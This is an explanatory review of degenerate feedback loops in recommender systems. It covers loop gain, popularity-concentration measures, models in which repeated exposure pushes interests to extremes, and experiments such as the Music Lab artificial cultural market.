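# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender and ranking systems: evidence on gradual drift and sudden change

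## How a ranking system learns from data it has shaped

A recommender chooses or orders items for a user, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social feed, products in a shop or places on a map. The term includes ranking systems, which only decide the order of a list. Most recommenders learn from engagement data, the record of users' clicks, plays, purchases and follows. But users mostly engage with items a recommender has already shown them, so the data partly reflects the recommender's own earlier output. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the data for later recommendations.

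A feedback loop is degenerate when it drives exposure (what the service shows a user), popularity or interests ever further from where they began, though one family of models gives the word a stricter mathematical sense. Public worry about this usually goes by the names "echo chamber", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001, and "filter bubble", which the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. Researchers have since defined these terms in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) made this complaint in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* and proposed studying the loop itself, one link at a time.

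### Once round the loop

Before a video service shows a viewer its home page, a model gives each candidate title a score, which estimates how likely she is to watch it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the classic method, matrix factorisation. The model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. The score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For example, if the lists had only two entries, comedy and drama, the model would give a viewer at (0.8, 0.2) a score of 0.74 for a comedy at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.34 for a drama at (0.2, 0.9). Real models learn their dimensions from the data, and these dimensions have no labels. Current systems compute the lists with neural networks but compare them in much the same way.

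Users engage mostly with the top of a ranking. Netflix had about 7,000 titles available in the United States in October 2025, but *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of engagement with Netflix's recommendations falls on the first ten titles of the first ten rows. That is 100 places, or about 1.4 per cent of the catalogue.

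An item's position then affects whether the viewer picks it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models this by multiplying an item's appeal by its rank raised to the power −0.8, which roughly matches observed click rates. An item in tenth place keeps about 16 per cent of the appeal it would have in first place. The service logs the play, and its engineers later retrain the model on the newly collected data.

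Suppose our viewer plays the comedy, and retraining moves the model's representation of her from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.85, 0.15). The comedy now scores 0.78 and the drama 0.31. The gap has grown from 0.40 to about 0.48, although her taste has not changed. She might have enjoyed the drama just as much if it had been on the page.

If the system never shows a user a particular drama, the log contains nothing about her response to it. A blank can mean that she dislikes the drama or that she never saw it, and the model cannot tell which. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an insider account of this problem on the short-video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The ranking model scores hundreds of videos per request but learns overwhelmingly from the ones that reach the screen. Categories that a user has not seen recently make up only 6.2 per cent of what the feed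 shows. The model also predicts less accurately in these categories, overestimating clicks by about 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in familiar ones.

This optimistic error is a little surprising, since the usual worry is that models underrate what they have rarely shown. Both errors occur. If the model overrates a video, the service shows it, few people click, and the next round of training corrects the score. An underrated video is never shown, so no data arrives to correct its score. The standard remedy is exploration, which means showing items of uncertain appeal to learn about them, but this is hard to do well. When Fan and colleagues inserted randomly chosen videos from unfamiliar categories, the number of new categories that users discovered rose by 0.12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The number rose by 3.47 per cent when they reused videos that the model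 had scored highly but the feed had never shown.

Each play that does reach the log reflects both the viewer's taste and the system's decision to show her that title in that place. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) model the observed ratings as the sum of the true ratings and the part that the recommender induced. Only the sum is visible, and they acknowledge that nobody can separate the two parts without strong assumptions about how the recommender works.

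### Three effects that need not come together

People worry that the feedback loop narrows what each person sees, concentrates popularity on fewer items, and changes people's tastes or opinions. They tend to conflate these three effects, but the effects are separate, and one can easily construct cases of each without the others.

The variety within each feed, the spread of popularity across the catalogue, and viewers' tastes and opinions can change separately. If a service with four viewers and four genres shows each viewer a different single genre, every feed is as narrow as it can be, but the genres stay equally popular. If it instead shows all four viewers the same twenty hits, drawn from every genre, each feed is broad, but the rest of the catalogue is not shown. Neither case requires anyone's taste to change. A persuasive documentary in a varied feed could also change a viewer's opinions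 without affecting the feed's variety or the spread of popularity.

Simulations also show that these effects can occur separately. Chaney and colleagues held their simulated users' preferences fixed, and behaviour still became more alike as the model retrained on its own output. They also found that two recommenders could make users about equally similar but spread consumption across items quite differently. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners and varied how often they accepted recommendations. At higher acceptance rates, individual users' consumption often became more varied, while total demand often became more concentrated.

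The third effect also needs a different kind of loop. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, distinguish a loop through the model, which retrains on reactions to its own recommendations, from one through the person, whose preferences shift in response to what the system suggests. Engagement data alone cannot establish the second, because a change in what someone plays may only reflect a change in what the service offered. Stray and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure separately what users engage with, what the service shows them and, generally by asking them, what they think.

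### Measuring concentration

Popularity is the easiest of the three to put a number on, and two measures dominate. The Gini coefficient takes the average difference between the shares of all pairs of items (counting each pair in both orders, and each item paired with itself) and divides it by twice the average share:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²s̄)

where n is the number of items, sᵢ is the share of item i, and s̄ is the average share. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, or HHI, is simply the sum of the squared shares.

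Four films with 25 per cent of plays each have a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one film takes 70 per cent and the others take 10 per cent each, six of the 16 ordered pairs differ by 60 percentage points and the rest are equal, so the average difference is 22.5 points. Dividing that by twice the average share, or 50 points, gives a Gini of 0.45. The HHI rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, the same as if a little under two films split the plays equally.

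The two measures can disagree when a catalogue grows. If four films that nobody watches are added to the four equal ones, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.5 but the HHI stays at 0.25. A study that counts unwatched titles can therefore report far more inequality than one that drops them, even if both use the same plays. Neither measure depends on which film is on top. If a different film takes the 70 per cent every week, both stay the same, although that market is very different from one with a permanent winner.

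### Loop gain

How far can a small deviation travel? The simplest model has one line:

x(t+1) = g·x(t)

Here x is a deviation from some baseline, such as the extra comedy in our viewer's feed, t counts trips round the loop, and g is the loop gain, the factor by which each trip multiplies the deviation. Deviations die out when g is below one and, at least in the equation, grow without limit when it is above one. After fifty trips, a deviation of 1 becomes about 0.08 if g = 0.95 and about 11.5 if g = 1.05.

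Crossing g = 1 changes the outcome qualitatively, but the deviation still grows gradually. At g = 1.05, it takes about 14 steps to double. A runaway loop is therefore different from a sudden jump, though people often conflate the two.

A loop with a gain below one can still greatly magnify a small, persistent bias. The calculation above assumes a single nudge. If something instead adds a push of 1 on every trip around the loop, such as a home page that always slightly favours comedies, the deviation settles at 1/(1 − g), which is 20 when g = 0.95. Sinha and colleagues use a version of this sum, with matrices in place of single numbers, in their method for recovering true ratings. The method assumes that the spectral radius, roughly the matrix counterpart of g, is below one. They say this amounts to assuming that the recommender's effects cannot dominate, so the method cannot test whether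 they do.

A deviation cannot grow forever, since a feed cannot be more than 100 per cent comedy. Stray and colleagues list other limits, including rules that force some variety into the feed, the limited hours in a day, and the influence of friends and other media. Once such limits take effect, the linear equation no longer holds, and the questions become where the system settles and whether it could settle in more than one place.

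### Drift, jumps and what would tell them apart

Ecologists have studied gradual and sudden change for decades, and their terms apply well to ranking systems. Gradual drift is change that accumulates in small steps, without a jump between stable states. A regime change is an abrupt move to a different stable state, caused by the system's own dynamics when some condition crosses a threshold. Lakes are the textbook example. Nutrients build up slowly while the water stays clear, and then the water quickly turns murky. An imposed change is an abrupt shift caused from outside the loop by a redesign, a policy or a fault. Hysteresis means that a state persists after the condition that produced it has been reversed. In the Dutch Lake Veluwe, underwater vegetation followed one path as phosphorus rose and a different one as it fell.

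A sudden jump in data can have several causes. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, stress that it may only reflect a sudden change in some outside factor. It may also come from a system that responds steeply around a threshold but has only one stable state for each set of conditions, so that it returns to its earlier state as soon as conditions do. They conclude that field data can give hints of alternative stable states but never proof, and that positive feedback produces such states only if it is strong enough. The existence of a feedback loop in a recommender is therefore little evidence, by itself, that the recommender has alternative stable states.

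Suppose comedy's share of all plays on the video service goes from 30 to 60 per cent in one week. The first place to look is the engineers' release log. If they shipped a new ranking model on the Monday, and a group of users who kept the old model shows no jump, the change was imposed. If nothing comparable changed outside the loop, a regime change becomes a live possibility, and three experiments that Scheffer and Carpenter describe for ecosystems have obvious counterparts:

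- Start identical copies of the system from different mixes of comedy and drama, and see whether they settle in different places.
- Disturb the system briefly, for instance by promoting dramas for a week, and see whether the new state outlasts the promotion.
- Raise a setting slowly, lower it again just as slowly, and see whether the system returns by the same path.

Drift would show none of these signatures, only a long slope with no break in it.

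All three require patience, because any system that responds slowly will look hysteretic if the experimenter reverses the setting too fast. Lake Zwemlust, also in the Netherlands, stayed clear for six years after managers altered its fish stock, then began returning to its earlier state. A recommender that trains on months of old logs has a similar lag, so a state that survives the first few weeks after a reversal may persist only because the recommender is still training on data from before it.

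### The missing comparison

Most disputes about recommenders depend on what users would have done without the recommender, which nobody observes directly. On Amazon in 2013 and 2014, about 30 per cent of visits to product pages came through recommendation links. That share can overstate the recommender's influence, because someone buying winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly surged while direct traffic to the items recommended beside them stayed flat, so that a general rise in demand for those items could not explain the extra clicks on them. From more than 4,000 such products, they estimated that at least 75 per cent of the visits through recommendation links would probably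 have happened without the links.

*Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method used at Spotify, a randomised holdback. Spotify withholds a recommendation from a small random share of eligible users and checks whether they stream the item within two days anyway. A model trained partly on this group let Spotify skip users who would probably find the music themselves. Impressions (single showings of a recommendation) fell by 7 per cent, with no significant loss of listening to recommended content. The researchers infer that about 93 per cent of impressions already made a difference, but this inference is loose because the 7 per cent depends on cut-offs that the engineers tuned to hit a target reduction.

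Netflix's figures fall between these two accounts. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. They also compare targeted users who are shown a title with average users who are not, and divide the difference in viewing into three parts that raw logs do not separate: 51.3 per cent reflects prior inclination, 41.9 per cent comes from targeting people whom a recommendation is especially likely to sway, and only 6.8 per cent is the effect of exposure alone.

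**Simulations** provide the missing comparison because researchers can run the same artificial population with and without a recommender, for as many rounds as they like, and set the loop gain themselves. Their weakness is that users' behaviour without the recommender is also assumed. In the model of Barlacchi and colleagues, users who ignore the recommender choose from a pool that is 40 per cent globally popular items, 40 per cent personal favourites and 20 per cent unknown ones. This mix is a reasonable guess, and the recommender's effect is measured against it. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) criticises the field for using very varied methods and reporting them in too little detail for others to replicate. Newer work such as *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces the formulas for users with language models, which makes the behaviour richer but the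 assumptions harder to inspect. Simulations are good for showing that a mechanism can produce an effect, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is on any real service.

**Audits** use automated accounts on the real platform and test one link in the loop well, from engagement to exposure. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), for example, reports that differences of 3 to 60 seconds in programmed watch time led to lasting differences in what accounts were recommended, though trending videos and the time of day may have contributed. However, bots have no tastes to change, and they may watch more persistently than any person would. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a partial fix. All the bots first watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube has the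 same viewing history for each. Some then continue with a real user's recorded choices, while others follow the recommendations by a fixed rule. Comparing the two groups separates the algorithm's contribution from the user's.

**Observational data** covers real people over long periods, and it is the only kind of evidence with much chance of capturing a rare jump. However, the confounding fully affects it unless researchers find a natural experiment like the Amazon surges. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies own most of the data and are reluctant to share it, so few of these studies can be repeated.

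Randomised experiments give the clearest causal evidence, but on a narrower question than it may seem. In an ordinary A/B test, half the users get one algorithm, half get another, and both algorithms retrain on everybody's data. If the new algorithm leads its users to watch a larger number of recent videos, the old one also learns about recent videos from those plays. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this symbiosis bias and reports signs of it in a field experiment on a system with millions of users. Engineers can keep the two groups' data apart, but each algorithm then learns from less data than it would in normal use.

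The other limit is duration, since the Spotify test tracked its results for two weeks. If a service retrains weekly, that covers two passes through the feedback loop. In that time, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.90 at a gain of 0.95 and grows to 1.10 at a gain of 1.05. Real users' habits vary from week to week, so distinguishing these two outcomes would take a very large experiment.

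## Models in which repeated exposure pushes interests to extremes

A mathematical model can follow thousands of cycles of the feedback loop if its designer specifies how exposure changes a person's interests. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind built such a model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), and the strict sense of "degenerate" comes from their definitions. In their model, the recommender keeps learning about the user while the user's interests also change.

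### From interest to click and back

The model has a single user. Her interest in item a at step t is an unbounded number, μₜ(a), positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. An item can be one film or a whole category, such as comedy. At each step the recommender chooses a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and the recommender updates its own model from the clicks. Her interest in the items she saw then changes.

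In the version that Jiang and colleagues simulated, the probability of a click is the sigmoid of her interest, σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). This function turns any number into a probability. An interest of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance of a click, 2 gives 88 per cent and −2 gives 12 per cent. A click adds a fixed amount δ(a) to her interest in the item, and a showing without a click subtracts it:

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) if she clicks

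μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) if she does not

Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved by ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items. Her interests are weakly degenerate if the limit superior of this distance is infinite with probability one, which means that the distance eventually exceeds any bound but may later fall back below it. They are strongly degenerate if the limit itself is infinite, which means that the distance eventually exceeds any bound and stays above it.

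The paper also distinguishes between two terms that people often use interchangeably. It uses "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, and "filter bubble" for the recommender's narrow selection of content. To study the echo chamber alone, it removes the recommender's choice by assuming a catalogue of one item, which the user sees forever. Its two main theorems describe this case.

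Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be a threshold level of interest at or above which the next showing has some chance of raising interest, and at or below which it has some chance of lowering it. These chances can be tiny, but they must vary continuously with interest. The proof is that a long enough run of outward steps would carry interest out of any given band around zero, and within that band such a run always has at least some fixed positive probability. Since the user keeps seeing the item forever, the run eventually happens.

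Theorem 2 shows that, under two additional conditions, interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability one. The first is that no single step exceeds some fixed size. The second is that once interest is far enough from zero in either direction, the average step points outward and its size stays above some fixed minimum. From far enough out, interest then has a better than even chance of never coming back, and each time it does come back, it has another chance to move out for good.

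An appendix covers a simpler linear version, μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b. This is the loop-gain equation with a gain of 1 + k and a constant push of b. The appendix also covers gains below −1, which make interest swing back and forth by growing amounts.

Jiang and colleagues call their conditions very mild, which is fair for Theorem 1. The condition in Theorem 2 is stronger than it seems, because the next comedy must raise a comedy fan's interest by at least some fixed amount on average, however devoted she already is.

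### One item worked by hand

Suppose the service shows our viewer comedy at every step, with δ = 0.01. Her interest rises by 0.01 with probability σ(μ) and falls by 0.01 otherwise, so it changes by δ(2σ(μ) − 1) per step on average.

| Interest μ | Chance of a click | Average step, δ = 0.01 | Average step, δ = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | −0.0024 | +0.0024 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52% | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |
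| 0.5 | 62% | +0.0024 | −0.0024 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.0076 | −0.0076 |
| 5 | 99% | +0.0099 | −0.0099 |

With a positive δ, zero is a tipping point for the direction in which interest drifts. A viewer who starts a little above it tends to become a comedy enthusiast, and one who starts a little below tends to go off comedy altogether. The change is gradual, though, because the average step never exceeds 0.01 and is smallest at zero. Near zero, each showing multiplies the interest by about 1.005, so a small interest takes about 140 showings to double. Further out, the step levels off and growth becomes linear.

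Ignoring luck, her interest takes about 300 showings to rise from 0.5 to 2, which raises the click rate from 62 to 88 per cent. At ten showings a day, that is a month of steady drift, and her click log would show no sudden jump. Luck matters only when an interest starts close to zero. An interest that starts at 0.1 has roughly a one-in-six chance of ending up negative, while for one that starts at 0.5 the chance is below one in a million.

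The timescale depends entirely on δ. If δ were 0.0001, the same change would take 30,000 showings. Jiang and colleagues chose δ for their simulation and did not estimate it from data on people.

### The simulation, and the items that do not diverge

In the simulation, the user had 100 items and saw five at each step, for 5,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues drew her starting interests at random between −1 and 1 and each item's δ between −0.01 and 0.01, and averaged the speed of degeneration over 30 runs. They compared five recommenders, which came out in this order, fastest first:

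- The optimal oracle knows every item's δ and always shows the five highest.
- The oracle knows the user's current interests and shows the five items she likes best.
- Thompson sampling has to learn from clicks. It keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate, draws one value at random from each, and shows the items with the highest draws.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, also learns from clicks. It adds a bonus to the click rate of items it has rarely shown, and it tries every new item before repeating an old one.
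- The random model picks five items at random.

Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. In Jiang and colleagues' plots, the top interests under Thompson sampling and UCB reach several tens of units, and 5,000 steps of 0.01 could produce at most 50. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge were the fastest, which raises the question of whether better prediction strengthens the loop.

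Jiang and colleagues conclude from Theorem 2 that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This cannot be right for all the values of δ they sampled, because about half are negative. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it. This could describe someone who cooks a recommended lasagne and then wants something else for a while. The last column of the table shows that the average step is then towards zero from both sides, so Theorem 2's condition fails. Interest ends up fluctuating around zero, mostly within 0.2 of it.

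Theorem 1 still applies, because the interest has some chance of stepping away from zero at any level. The hovering interest is therefore weakly degenerate in the strict sense. However, it would take more than 10⁸⁰ showings on average to get from 0 to 2, so we can infer almost nothing about a real user's experience from weak degeneracy alone.

The main result holds despite this mistake, because a recommender that learns from clicks will drop items stuck near a 50 per cent click rate in favour of items climbing towards 100 per cent. The mistake matters more for the random model, because the authors calculate its long-run speed as if all 100 items diverged. A related problem is that they describe the optimal oracle as maximising long-run clicks, but it doesn't account for whether the user likes an item, so it will keep showing her something she mildly dislikes until she never clicks on it.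 Their own results include such negative runaways.

### Why exploration can backfire, and what a growing catalogue does

Adding a little random noise to the oracle's scores speeds up degeneration. Without noise, the oracle keeps recommending the five items the user liked best at the start, which may not be the ones with the largest δ. Noise occasionally causes other items to be shown, and those with a large δ rise into the top five and stay there. In runs of 20,000 steps, Jiang and colleagues found that degeneration was faster with every noise level they tested than with none, but larger amounts sped it up less.

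Purely random recommendation delays the move to extremes but does not prevent it, because it keeps showing every item. A larger fixed catalogue also only delays it, and only with some recommenders. UCB, for example, needs 2,000 steps to show each of 10,000 items once. With the two oracles, a larger catalogue speeds up the move to extremes because it contains more extreme items for them to recommend.

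To stop the process altogether, a service would have to limit how often the user sees any one item. Suppose the limit is 100 showings and the feed has five places. After t steps the service has filled 5t places, so it needs at least t/20 different items. If the catalogue grows more slowly than linearly, the service will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Linear growth is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the recommender also has to use the new items. When the catalogue grew linearly, both oracles still degenerated, while Thompson sampling stopped degenerating.

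Interests seemed to stop drifting under the random model and UCB even when the catalogue grew only with the square root of time. The runs were probably too short for this to be a counterexample, at least for the random model. In 10,000 steps, random selection would show a given original item about 130 times, which could move interest by at most 1.3.

This remedy works better for films than for genres, because a video service can add new films every week but cannot keep inventing genres. If our viewer is interested in comedy in general and not in particular comedies, as the model allows, new releases will not help her.

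### Preference amplification at Facebook

Real recommenders use a person's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, then at Harvard, and Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook pointed out that Jiang and colleagues' theory leaves this out, and built a model around matrix factorisation. They also criticised the theory for having no systematic way of choosing items, which is true of its theorems but not of its simulation.

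In the model, σ(s) is the predicted chance that the user likes an item with score s. The recommender picks items at random but favours those with high scores, and the parameter β controls how strongly it favours them. After each reaction, the recommender adjusts the list of numbers that represents the user to reduce its prediction error.

The crucial assumption is that a user's true chance of liking an item is always further from 50 per cent than the system's prediction, on the same side. The size of the gap depends on her sensitivity, γ, and on a drift function proportional to s·e^(−s²), which approaches zero quickly at high scores. With γ = 0.5, for example, a prediction of 62 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 79 per cent. When the recommender raises its estimate to match, her true rate rises again, and the process repeats.

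The condition for runaway is that the items' features span every dimension of the model, so no direction of taste scores zero on every item. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the only resting point is a user who is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the user's taste vector grows longer at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated and on the same scale, every non-zero score moves away from zero and keeps its sign.

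A score can grow at every step and still stay below a fixed limit, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on never reaches 2. The proof covers any schedule of learning rates, including ones that shrink so fast that the total movement stays finite, and the paper leaves the speed of divergence as an open question. The drift also becomes tiny at high scores. With γ = 0.5, the gap between true and predicted rates is 17 percentage points at a score of 0.5, half a point at 2, and about 0.002 points at 3. So the model predicts rapid amplification of mild preferences and hardly any of strong ones.

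In simulations with 100,000 artificial items, and with real film and song ratings, the user's list kept growing, and it grew faster for more sensitive users. A higher β made the recommendations narrow sooner. Kalimeris and colleagues then tested remedies on a catalogue in which a small share of items represented problematic content. Cutting this share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent did not stop the recommender from finding such items for a user inclined towards them, because ordinary items with similar features led it to them. Slowing the system's updates to its model of the user worked better and kept recommendations more varied.

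The researchers could not feasibly change the learning rate of Facebook's live video recommender, so they tested a cruder remedy. They selected users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos seen over a week. For a treatment group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The experiment ran for three weeks with about 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

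The experiment is good evidence that demotion can work without reducing engagement, but weak evidence that exposure had changed anyone's taste. If these users had become more interested in borderline videos, one would expect demoting them to reduce engagement, at least at first. Engagement rose instead, which fits better with a recommender that had overestimated their interest from the start.

### Can interest grow without limit?

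The most obvious objection to these models is that they let interest grow without limit, which real interest doesn't do. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a reason to doubt Jiang and colleagues' update rule. The appendix to Jiang and colleagues' paper partly answers the objection. The theorems also hold on a bounded scale if "degenerate" means approaching a bound, so the infinity comes partly from the choice of scale.

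This does not make the prediction plausible, though. A user with an interest of 20 would turn the item down about twice in a billion showings, and the simulated users' interests exceeded 20. Curmei and colleagues consider a model implausible if it predicts that people end up consuming a single type of content with near certainty, and they note that audits of real platforms have not found the strong extremism that such theories imply.

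They propose rules based on experimental psychology instead. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar. Each time an item is shown, a person's tastes move a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards it, so the steps shrink as their tastes get closer to the item. Another is hedonic adaptation, in which tastes return to a personal baseline whatever the system recommends. They prove that these rules, separately or combined, keep preferences within bounds under any sequence of recommendations.

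The experiments that Jiang and colleagues cite show that exposure can raise or lower liking. In one, each extra viewing of a product's proportions raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. Laboratory studies often find that liking rises over the first exposures and later falls. To represent this pattern in Jiang and colleagues' model, δ would have to start positive and turn negative, but the model gives each item a fixed δ, whose sign decides whether interest runs away.

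A tipping point can exist even when interest is limited. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a user whose opinion lies between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at 1 if the opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 otherwise, and each showing moves the opinion part of the way toward that content. A user at 0.51 drifts to 1 and a user at 0.49 drifts to 0. The threshold is part of the recommender's rule, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model it is a property of the user. If one recommendation in five is random instead, opinions still settle on average at about 0.9 or 0.1, although a chance run of opposite content can carry a user across 0.5.

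People also lose interest in things. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, reran the DeepMind model with δ drawn only from 0 to 0.01, which avoids the problem of negative values. They found that random fluctuations in interest did not prevent runaway growth if they averaged out to zero, but that occasional resets did, however small their probability. By their formula, a complete reset once every thousand steps on average caps the expected interest at about 5, and one every hundred steps caps it at about 0.5. A cap of 5 still allows a click rate of 99 per cent, so whether resets prevent extreme behaviour depends on how often they happen. They leave that frequency to be estimated from real users.

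### Related items and connected users

Models that treat items as independent oddly allow a user's interest in comedy to grow indefinitely without any loss of interest in drama. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, instead represent taste as a direction in a space of attributes, so moving towards one thing means moving away from others. Each item shifts the user's taste towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it.

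If the system keeps showing a user the same item indefinitely, her taste converges on that item or its exact opposite, whichever is closer to her initial taste. With a step size of 0.01, it takes about 300 showings for her affinity to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So there is still a tipping point, and movement is still gradual, when items are related and preferences have limits. Related items also make a new remedy possible. If the catalogue is varied enough and her tastes are known, the system can mix items so that their effects on her preferences nearly cancel, leaving those preferences roughly where they were.

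Jiang and colleagues also assume a single user whom nobody else influences, and conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user's own dynamics. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, reach a different conclusion for a network of users with opinions on several linked topics. Without a recommender, the opinions in their model always settle. Mariano and Frasca then add a recommender that chooses the best policy for an objective. The objective rewards agreement between content and opinion (a stand-in for engagement) and penalises polarisation, departures from the opinions people would otherwise hold, and heavy-handed recommendation.

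In this model, instability comes from how the designers weight the system's goals, not from the users. If the penalties on polarisation and departure add up to 1 and the penalty on heavy-handedness is also 1, the paper's condition for a well-behaved system reduces to an engagement weight below 2. Above that, good behaviour is no longer guaranteed, and the paper gives examples in which the optimal policy leaves opinions unstable.

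Users' social contacts and their own reactions can also limit a recommender's effect. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that diversifying each person's feed may do little if people mostly talk to others who agree with them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who respond to recommendations by consuming less, and identifies cases in which they end up better off than passive users despite the content they miss.

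### Interests that nobody can observe

Jiang and colleagues say a main limitation is that interests are hidden, so anyone studying degeneration in practice needs a good proxy for them. Clicks alone are not enough, because if our viewer's click rate on comedies rises from 62 to 88 per cent, exactly as the worked example predicts, the service may just have become better at picking comedies she likes. Past choices may cause later ones, or both may reflect a fixed taste that nobody recorded, a problem that Zielnicki and colleagues trace to the economist James Heckman's work in 1981.

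The Facebook model makes the distinction even less clear, because it defines the user's true preferences relative to the system's estimate of them. Curmei and colleagues object that this may get the causation wrong. Under this model, if engineers corrected the estimate, the user's tastes would change even though she had seen nothing new.

Engineers are still working on better proxies. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) treats signals from a short-video feed as noisy measurements of one underlying preference, and separates out engagement predictable from video length, session context and the user's general habits. This may give a cleaner estimate of what someone prefers now, but earlier recommendations may have helped to form that preference. Dean and Morgenstern address the original question more directly by working out when a user's initial preferences can be recovered from her reactions,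 even though each recommendation changes the preferences it is meant to reveal. But their method takes as given the rule by which preferences change, which differs between these models.

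## How recommendations concentrate popularity

Popularity is easier to study than hidden interests, and researchers have used both simulations and experiments on real people. Most of these studies find that recommendations concentrate popularity, though the size of the effect depends on the recommender's design and on what people would use instead.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose two new films appeal equally to viewers, but by luck the first has 51 plays and the second has 49. If the service gives them exposure in proportion to past plays, the first film will get about 51 per cent of future plays, so its lead in share of plays will last but not grow.

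A ranking, by contrast, puts the leader first however small the lead. Under the position rule that Chaney and colleagues used, an item in second place keeps 57 per cent of the appeal it would have in first place. If plays follow appeal, the first film now gets about 64 per cent of them, so its lead grows from 2 percentage points to 27. The next round of data then seems to confirm that viewers prefer the first film.

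The lead stops growing at that point, because a film cannot rise above first place. The loop gain is well above one for a small lead and below one for a lead of more than 27 points. The gaps are wider with more films, since twentieth place has only 9 per cent of the appeal of first place.

Popularity bias also comes from the data. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories have chosen. This method can match a film to new viewers only if the film already has some viewers. The recommender can therefore suggest a hit with thousands of viewers to almost anyone, but it cannot suggest an obscure film that nobody has watched.

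Even personalised lists can add to the concentration. Each list is short, and people with similar histories get similar lists, so many users choose among the same few items.

### Eight copies of one music market

In a real market, a song's history happens only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have become a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market eight times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to as many songs as they liked and download any for free.

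Salganik and colleagues randomly placed each participant in an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, or in one of eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, and each world had about 700 participants. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

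The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, and unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For the independent group, they repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared those. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the averages:

| | Gini, no counts shown | Gini, counts shown | Unpredictability, no counts shown | Unpredictability, counts shown |
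|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Experiment 2, sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

In the second experiment, a song's market share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between worlds, compared with 0.4 points between random halves of the independent group. The average song's share was 2.1 per cent. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

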